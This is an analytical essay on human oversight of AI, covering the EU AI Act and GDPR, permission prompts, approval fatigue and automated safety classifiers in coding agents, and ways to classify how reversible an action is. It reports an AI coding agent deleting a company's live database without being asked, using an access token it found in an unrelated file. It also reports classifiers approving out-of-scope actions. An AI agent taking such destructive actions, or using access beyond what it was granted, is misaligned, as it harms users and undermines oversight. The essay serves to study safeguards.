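Article 14 of the EU AI Act is weaker than a requirement that humans make the final choice. Apart from a special rule on biometric identification, it doesn't require a person to approve each result before it takes effect. Being able to "reverse the output" also falls short of reversibility, because withdrawing a diagnosis doesn't undo an unnecessary operation the patient has already had.

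The Act covers most medical AI through the rules on medical devices. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, software counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale and it is a medical device or a safety component of one. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment. Makers of some simple devices can certify their own products, so those products may not count as high-risk.

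When the EU revised the Act in 2026, the industry tried to change this. MedTech Europe (2026), a trade association, wanted the requirements to apply only through the device rules. Machinery got such an exemption, but medical devices did not. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They apply to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as in recruitment, from 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, therefore, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone.

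It will also not cover some systems after 2028. Software already on the market before the deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The revision also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but only to take measures that support such knowledge. More changes may follow, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

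A doctor who asks a general chatbot like ChatGPT for a diagnosis may be using a product that these rules don't cover, because software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Qazi and colleagues tested this kind of use.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example if the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data. A screening programme that let AI clear scans would have to consider whether an all-clear is such a decision, and a woman whose cancer the AI missed would have a good argument that it is.

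An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By that reasoning, a doctor's signature might do little to take a decision outside Article 22 if the doctor nearly always signs what the software proposes.

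### Whether the overseer can do the job

The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had most of the abilities that Article 14 lists. They had trained in the limits of AI, and they could ignore any recommendation or choose not to look at it. The bad advice still lowered their scores. A manufacturer could therefore give overseers every listed ability and still not achieve the effective oversight the article requires.

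Green (2022) predicted this kind of failure in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a review of 41 policies. Green argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. More worryingly, the policies then make bad systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human who checks the results and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then get a say in whether to go ahead.

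The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, has similar doubts. In a September 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decision-making, it examined common assumptions about how people monitor such systems and found many of them too optimistic.

A defender of Article 14 could argue that it was never meant to work alone, because the AI Act also has rules on accuracy, testing and data. The overseer is there to catch the errors that remain. A doctor who catches half of them is still better than nobody, provided the doctor doesn't also change too many correct answers to wrong ones. This is a fair reason to have an overseer, but it doesn't justify treating the overseer as proof that a system is safe.

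*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) offers a more useful way to judge a particular arrangement. It argues that oversight is effective only if the overseer has enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Here is how these four conditions might apply to a doctor who uses diagnostic AI.

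| Condition | What the doctor needs | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | the ability to reject the answer and change the treatment | the hospital has already acted on the result |
| Knowledge | signs that this particular answer may be wrong | a wrong answer reads just like a right one |
| Self-control | the energy and attention to check | a long shift or a long queue |
| Fitting intentions | a wish to find the AI's errors | pressure to agree, or fear of blame for overruling it |

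The law is most specific about causal power, such as the ability to override or stop the system, but a lack of that power was probably the least of the problems in these trials. The doctors could always reject the AI's advice, but they didn't know when they should. The traffic light was meant to provide some of that knowledge. Independent readings also provide it, because the hospital can use disagreements between them to find the cases that need another look. MASAI focused readers' attention on the scans most likely to need it.

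Before a hospital relies on its doctors as a safeguard, it could test them on old cases with known outcomes, mixing wrong AI answers in with the right ones and counting how many errors the doctors catch and how many right answers they reject. The test would have to use realistic shifts and caseloads, since a doctor with 12 minutes for a written case may be far more careful than the same doctor at the end of a night shift.

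## Approving commands: permission prompts in coding agents

The doctors in those trials judged about six cases each, whereas a programmer who works with a coding agent may have to approve a hundred actions in a day, most of them routine. Coding agents write software by reading and editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. A command can delete files or change a system that customers are using, so these agents usually come with permission prompts, which require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it.

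Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents how prompts work in its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, a command goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as `npm test`, which runs a project's tests.
2. The program around the model checks whether the command needs approval. Most commands that only read, such as listing files, run without a prompt.
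3. For other commands, the program pauses and shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a question asking whether to proceed.
4. The person picks an answer: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to automatic approval; or no.
5. After a plain "no", the agent stops. If the person adds a comment to the "no", the agent receives it as the reason and continues working.

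This is human final choice, and the program enforces it, because the model can't run the command until someone presses a key.

The person often has little to go on, though. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the file, which the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives that example in an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

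### How allow-rules replace the prompts

When a person chooses "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves an allow-rule in the project's settings. The rule also applies to later sessions, so one click can approve hundreds of future commands.

In Claude Code, an asterisk in a permission rule matches any text, so how much the rule permits depends on where the asterisk is. The rule `git log *` lets the agent look through a project's history, while `git *` also lets it discard work or overwrite that history. `python *` permits even more, because the agent can write any program and then run it with Python. The "don't ask again" button saves only the rule it displays, but people can write broader rules by hand.

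Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for commands by June 2026. It gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and 43% for rules like the Python one, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. It also reports that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a command or used a mode that skips the prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. So for many people, human final choice had largely disappeared before Anthropic changed the default.

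A saved rule is also weak evidence of what the user wants. In a study of 16 users described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code offers, and it presents these figures as a sign of approval fatigue.

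The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject exactly those and approve 99.5% of prompts, more than the real users do.

The contrast with plans also has an innocent explanation. Rejecting a plan is a normal step in co-planning, and Claude Code labels the button for it "No, keep planning". People may reject a plan because they have thought of a better one, whereas there is rarely a better way to run the tests. The 39% figure suggests that people engage more when asked what they want. It doesn't show that they catch the errors, and people in the plan-then-execute experiment mostly missed them.

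Surveys give more direct evidence of fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people don't like to admit this. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

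But 76.6% also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. If they do, they save their attention for the commands that matter, and skimming the rest is sensible. An experiment has to test whether people behave as they reported.

### The planted command

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

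The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. An automated check, given the same commands, stopped 89%.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. If these testers had reviewed everything the check passed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen by about half a percentage point.

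The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's blocking rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start.

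Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. One likely reason is that they were working in an environment set up for the study, where deleting a database would not have hurt them or anyone else. Programmers whose own work is at risk would presumably check commands more carefully, but how much more is unknown.

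The comparison may also overstate how well the check works. Anthropic built the check to block certain kinds of command, ran the test, and sells the product in which the check replaces the prompts. The test report doesn't include the number of harmless commands the check would have stopped in the same sessions. That number matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

People did much better in two independent experiments. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* assigned 34 of its 113 participants, none of them software professionals, to per-action approval throughout a scripted day. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 20 of their 80 volunteers use a conventional prompt.

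| | Unsafe requests per person | Share that people blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1, partway through a session | 13.6% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Much of the overreach in the scripted day was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about two thirds of the overreach. But the table suggests that the rate in Anthropic's test was low partly because bad requests were rare. People who see a bad request every two or three prompts keep looking for the next one, while those who have seen fifty harmless requests in a row expect the next to be harmless too. Programmers' real work is more like the second situation, so Anthropic's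 test is the most realistic of the three in that respect.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because both percentages leave out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in one mode, that mode will look safer than it is.

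It seems safe to conclude that the check is better than an inattentive person at spotting clearly dangerous commands, but it is unclear whether it is better than an attentive one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

### Better prompts, at a price

Some of the failures occur because the prompt leaves out relevant information. In a scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and tool are acceptable, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the forbidden rows.

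The team tested a prompt that repeats the user's original restriction and states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the new one. People approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with this prompt, compared with 55.0% with the conventional one. Most of the improvement came from having the information, since people approved 32.5% when shown a plain chronological log of events. The difference between the log and the new prompt could be due to chance.

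The better prompt took people 33 seconds instead of 16 and felt considerably more demanding. At a hundred prompts a day, the difference adds up to about 28 minutes. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Because each person made only 12 decisions, the experiment can't show whether anyone would still read such a prompt after a month. The better prompt seems best suited to a few important actions.

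Asking people to set rules in advance worked less well. In the scripted day, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions through prompts. They approved two thirds of the overreach they saw, and blocked about 40% of overreach in total.

### The check that replaced the prompts

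On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic now lists it as the usual starting mode in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan. It works roughly like this:

1. The user's own rules apply first, except that auto mode ignores allow-rules wide enough to permit almost any program.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder mostly go ahead without review.
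3. A second model, called the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. It aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems or sending private data elsewhere.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the prompts come back.

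On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, routine commands move from level 5, where the system acts if the person approves, to about level 7, where it acts and the person can see what it did.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. It works in two passes. Anthropic describes tests of an earlier version in which a quick first pass stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second look at the stopped actions cut that share to 0.4%. The second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%, on a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted.

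In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but the classifier could treat it as if it did.

Other coding agents have similar checks. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the one in the code editor Cursor, where it is the default for new users. It can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption, so it rarely gets in the way. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many dangerous actions it misses.

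An independent test produced much less favourable results than Anthropic's. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the automated check approves.

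Across these tasks, the check in Claude Code approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, while Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's 93%. The checks also blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate actions. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that forbade them appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had looked up, so the check had no access to it. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits, the checks approved 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones.

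This is compatible with the 89% figure. The danger of the planted commands was obvious from the commands themselves, while deleting a folder is dangerous only if the folder belongs to someone else. The limits in the experiment were also complete and correct, and limits written by a busy user would not always be.

Even when the user had stated a limit, Codex's check did not always enforce it. In one run, it classed 30 medium-risk actions as probably not authorised by the user, then approved 16 of them. Its reasons nearly always included that the action was reversible or small. A designer might accept this reasoning for the user's own files, but here the files and jobs could belong to a colleague who had not agreed to it.

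### What is left for the person

A person can help most by stating limits before the agent starts. When Yang and colleagues reran every task with the limits in the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. In Claude Code, the classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message, as apparently happened to Yue, and recommends a deny-rule for any limit that must hold.

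Once the agent is running, the person can watch and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage before auto mode became the default, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

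Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the new strategy would spare users some of the dull monitoring that people do badly. However, someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so the interruption rate would rise once experienced users stopped doing so, even if they paid no more attention than before. The study did not measure whether they interrupted at the right moments. An interruption may also come too late to prevent damage, whereas a permission prompt appears before the command runs.

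Agents also stop on their own, which gives the person an active role. On complex tasks, they did so more often than people interrupted them. They stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and also to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%).

Auto mode works against this because it encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. Such questions would have helped with the vague requests in Yang and colleagues' test.

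In the February study, only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models through its programming interface appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). But Claude judged each action on its own, without seeing most of the systems affected. Even if the estimate is right, an agent that takes 250 actions a day would take about two irreversible ones a day.

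A sensible design would ask a person about those two and leave the rest to the check. Some people who build automated workflows already do something like this. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined 50 published "loops", which are reusable instructions that let an agent start a task, check its own result and repeat until it is done. Human approval appeared in 36% of them, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial, external or in production (on systems already in use). The loops come from a single catalogue and one person classified them, so the percentage is only a rough guide to practice.

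Anthropic similarly recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users can enforce this with an "ask" rule, which restores the prompt for a chosen kind of command even in auto mode. People are more likely to read each prompt if they see only a few a day. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts also show whether and how an action can be undone, because deleting a file that has a backup is a much smaller decision than deleting the only copy.

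## Executing: a deleted company database and what can be undone

A permission prompt can show that a file has a backup only if somebody knows the backup exists. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. More than 30 hours later, PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, still could not tell the founder whether it could recover the data.

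### A nine-second deletion

The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the deletion on X the next day. The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It went through these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test version of the system, when it came across a login credential that did not match.
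2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway one command, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID.
5. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume at once. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared too.

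The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### The missing checks

| Step | Missing check | Could a person have used it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing to delete a volume | a question to the user | Yes, Crane could simply have said no |
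| Searching for a token | a limit on which files the agent could read | Only in advance, by someone who knew the token was dangerous |
| Using the token | a token that worked only for domains | Apparently not, because Railway did not offer one |
| Sending the command | a prompt explaining what the volume contained | Yes, if the person read it |
| Deleting the volume | a delay before the deletion became final | Yes, Crane noticed within minutes |
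| Losing the backups | a recent copy stored elsewhere | Yes, if PocketOS had kept one |

The easiest check would have been for the agent to ask a question at the first step. The agent had written rules, and in its later explanation to Crane it listed the ones it had broken. One banned destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but as quoted it covered only commands in Git, the system programmers use to record versions of their code. As in the OpenClaw e-mail incident, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because it was written afterwards.

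Crane complains that every Railway token has unlimited powers. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab points out that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that the one the agent used had the widest access possible. But he admits that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Narrower tokens existed, but apparently none that could only manage domains. If Crane's domains belonged to the live system, a token limited to that system would still have allowed the agent to delete the live database.

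Neither of them mentions a permission prompt in Cursor. If one had appeared, it would probably have shown the raw command. Crane might have spotted the word "delete", but the volume's ID was a string of letters and numbers that didn't indicate live data. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. The host would then enforce human final choice. This would probably work better than prompts in the editor, because the confirmations would be rare.

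Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough to save the data.

### What Railway recovered

Railway recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the team had restored PocketOS's backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. But PocketOS waited about two days in total. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows a post by Crane dated Monday 27 April. Time zones may explain the difference.

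It is less clear which copy Railway restored. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not customers set up their own, and that the agent's command only made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but he doesn't say which of the two Railway used. He writes that PocketOS has "all their data", whereas PC Gamer reports that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". If Railway restored a backup, anything PocketOS saved between that backup and the deletion could still be missing. Any loss must have been small, because Crane announced the recovery with relief and reported no gap.

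Other details differ because some reports are wrong. Leib wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product, and places the incident on the Saturday. Crane's own post puts it on Friday afternoon, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also dates it to Friday 24 April.

Railway then changed the API so that deleted volumes remain recoverable for 48 hours, as they do when deleted through the website, and delayed the deletion of backups too. A reply in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, on Railway's support forum, confirms the new grace period. Railway also promised to make it clearer how much access each token gives. Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward". That is true of instant deletion, but an agent that finds a powerful token can still start a deletion, and someone has to notice within 48 hours to recover the data.

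### A television series with no working backup

A similar loss in Sweden seems not to have involved AI. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted a whole edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources had told Aftonbladet that the production company gave the agent access to the server, but the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) still described an agent deleting the season, although its summary gave TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup. TV4's investigation found that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

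The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. They will end up with a similar season after repeating work that took hundreds of days, according to Örn's report. PocketOS got its data back in two days because Railway had a usable copy. In both cases, the damage depended much more on the backup than on who or what deleted the data.

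### Five classes of action

The usual way to limit agents is to give them permission to use some tools and not others, but permission doesn't tell anyone whether a mistake is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose labelling each action an agent can take with one of five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | nothing changes | reading a row in a database | act |
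| R1, restorable | the actor can bring back the exact earlier state | editing a private file after saving a copy | act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | a known second action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | creating a database table, which may leave a trace when deleted | ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | closing a browser tab that contains an unsaved draft | ask every time |
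| R4, irreversible | nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | sending private data to an outsider | never act without explicit permission |

An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect. An action not on the list counts as R4 unless the tool's maker has supplied a trusted description of it.

R1 requires restoration, meaning an exact return to the earlier state, and Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for it:

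1. **The earlier state was saved in full,** either in a version history that the actor can reach or in a copy made before the action.
2. **The actor can write that state back** with the authority it already has, without help from another person.
3. **No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.** Deleting a public post does not make its readers forget it.

A log of everything an agent did might meet the first requirement and still fail the other two.

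The PocketOS deletion failed the second requirement. Railway had a copy, but neither Crane nor the agent could restore it, so in hindsight the deletion was R3. That weekend it looked like R4 to Crane, whose only accessible backup was three months old. A designer labeling the command beforehand, without knowing about Railway's disaster backups, should also have chosen R4.

Under Railway's new policy, deleting an unused test volume is R1 for 48 hours, because Railway keeps the data and the customer can restore it without help. After that it is R3 or R4 again. Deleting a live database is harder to classify, because Waghmare and Sufi put actions that affect a system's availability in R3, and Abdelwahab does not explain whether a database keeps running during the grace period. If it goes offline, the rental firms lose access to their bookings, and the deletion also fails the third requirement.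 So deleting a live database probably still belongs in R3, although the likely harm has fallen from days without data to a short outage.

### Sorting 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft a list that classifies 536 tools from 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Each tool is classified by its broadest effect, and rules can lower the class for narrower uses. These rules have to be strict. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something.

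Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. The sample included every tool that the list placed in R1 or R2.

| Class on the list | Tools on the list | Tools rated in the review | Ratings that matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 |
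| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 |

Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the list, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample overrepresented the difficult classes, so the match rises to about 74% if we weight each class by how common it is on the list. The disagreement is worst in R1, where Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a higher class. It also matters most there, because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something first and tell the user afterwards.

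Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Saving a change to a shared project may automatically notify other people. Such side effects don't count under the written rules, but a reviewer who counts them will find that an outsider has seen the change. Sufi's ratings also differed from the list on who could carry out the recovery.

The review is also a weak check on the list. Sufi co-wrote the paper, and for 139 of the 148 ratings Sufi batch-approved an AI's proposals. This is the passive role that the refund clerk had. At least one proposal was wrong. The AI rated a browser search tool R0, although the tool can also write its results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the review is not independent and do not treat the match as a measure of accuracy.

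Tool makers can already attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 differed from the list. R2 can't be derived from the hints, because they don't describe whether a second action could compensate for the first. For 61 of the 118 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask. The hints would let 20 tools run that the list would stop, and would stop 41 that the list would allow.

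### When undoing erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing an action work. They tried most of them once on an untouched system and once after another person had made a change.

Suppose an agent edits the first paragraph of a report, and a colleague then adds a figure to the third. Someone notices that the agent's edit was wrong and restores the copy saved before that edit. The file now matches the original, but the colleague's figure is gone. In every test in which someone had edited the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work.

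The researchers tried two safer methods. One restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the file as it was for a person to sort out. The other, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to identify the agent's changes, then reversed only those. The merge kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, it also left the decision to a person.

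In Git, a saved set of changes is called a commit, and the usual undo command removes the latest one. The command worked after an ordinary commit. But if a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, it removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. In another test, the agent made its commit while Git was combining two versions of the project. Undoing the commit brought back the files but not Git's record that it was combining versions. The list had put commits in R1, and Waghmare and Sufi concluded from these tests that this label needs a condition.

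The database tests gave similar results:

- **New table:** The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and then the test deleted the table. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the other person's row was gone.
- **Changed value:** The database saved the agent's change immediately, so its built-in rollback command had nothing left to reverse. A saved copy of the old value solved this. The test restored the old value only if the row still held the agent's value, which protected any later change to that row.

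An undo can therefore make everything look as it did before and still destroy somebody's work. PocketOS must have faced this problem when its data came back. By then it had been running on the three-month-old backup since at least Saturday, and the rental firms had been re-entering bookings by hand. Swapping in the recovered database would have erased any new bookings, while keeping the old backup would have lost three months of records. In its account, Railway does not explain how PocketOS combined the two.

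Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to check particular claims, and each test used only two or four short pieces of text. The tests show that the failures can happen but don't measure how often. They also don't cover overlapping changes, because each change finished before the next began. On a busy system, someone might save a change while an undo is still running.

An action's class can also depend on details an agent is unlikely to know. When the researchers reopened a closed browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

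### No fewer approvals

If the classes could identify many harmless changes, agents would have to ask for approval less often. Waghmare and Sufi checked this with records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, mostly customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A simple rule that requires approval for anything that changes data would have produced 1,895 requests, while the system with classes would have produced 1,904.

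The total hardly changed because few of the agents' actions fell into R1. Only 31 of the 203 listed tools that change anything are in that class, and customer service consists largely of changes to bookings and orders, which affect other people. Saving a copy before each eligible file edit would have removed one of the 1,904 requests. Classes might help more with a coding agent that works on private files, but the study did not test this.

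The classes could still supply the information about reversibility that Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show. A tired programmer would learn much more from "Delete this volume (R4, no usable backup found)" than from a command with an ID in it. No experiment has yet tested whether people who see such labels make better decisions.

### A score instead of a class

A fixed label can't take account of the current situation, such as whether a booking is still within its free cancellation period. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a system that looks for a way to undo an action just before the agent takes it. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and under what conditions. POLAR then checks these notes against the current data and gives each undo step a score between 0 and 1:

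- **Exact reversal:** the score is *w*, the note-writer's confidence that the reversal works.
- **Reversal under a condition:** the score is *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Compensation:** the score is *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- **Irreversible use or an effect on the outside world:** the score is 0.

The overall score is that of the weakest step:

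score = min(step 1, step 2, …)

Suppose an agent plans to change a passenger's seat and cancel a return flight. The seat change is easy to reverse and scores 0.95. The cancellation has a known remedy (*w* = 1) but a loss of 0.3, so it scores 0.70. The whole plan scores 0.70, and POLAR refuses it because that is below the 0.80 threshold.

The score adapts to the situation and gives designers a threshold to adjust, but it doesn't distinguish a partial reversal from an uncertain one. An exact reversal that the note-writer is only 70% sure about also scores 0.70. In the earlier example the passenger will certainly lose some money, while here they may lose nothing or the reversal may fail completely. The five classes would label the earlier example R2 and this one a doubtful R1. Both systems depend on people having described the tools correctly, and POLAR finds a possible way back without testing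 that it works.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service tasks with six models in three industries. Compared with no safeguard, it raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. On airline tasks, the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest got worse. On retail tasks, five of the six got worse. One likely reason is that customers often want something irreversible. Someone who asks a shop to cancel an order has already decided, so refusing because nobody can reinstate the order doesn't help them.

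The version of POLAR in this test refused risky actions without asking anyone. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm, which would suit such customers better, but they do not report comparable results for it. Waghmare and Sufi's system asks a person by default about any action classed R2 or higher. They suggest the two approaches could work together. For example, POLAR could search for an undo step and the classes could determine who must approve the action, but nobody has tested this.

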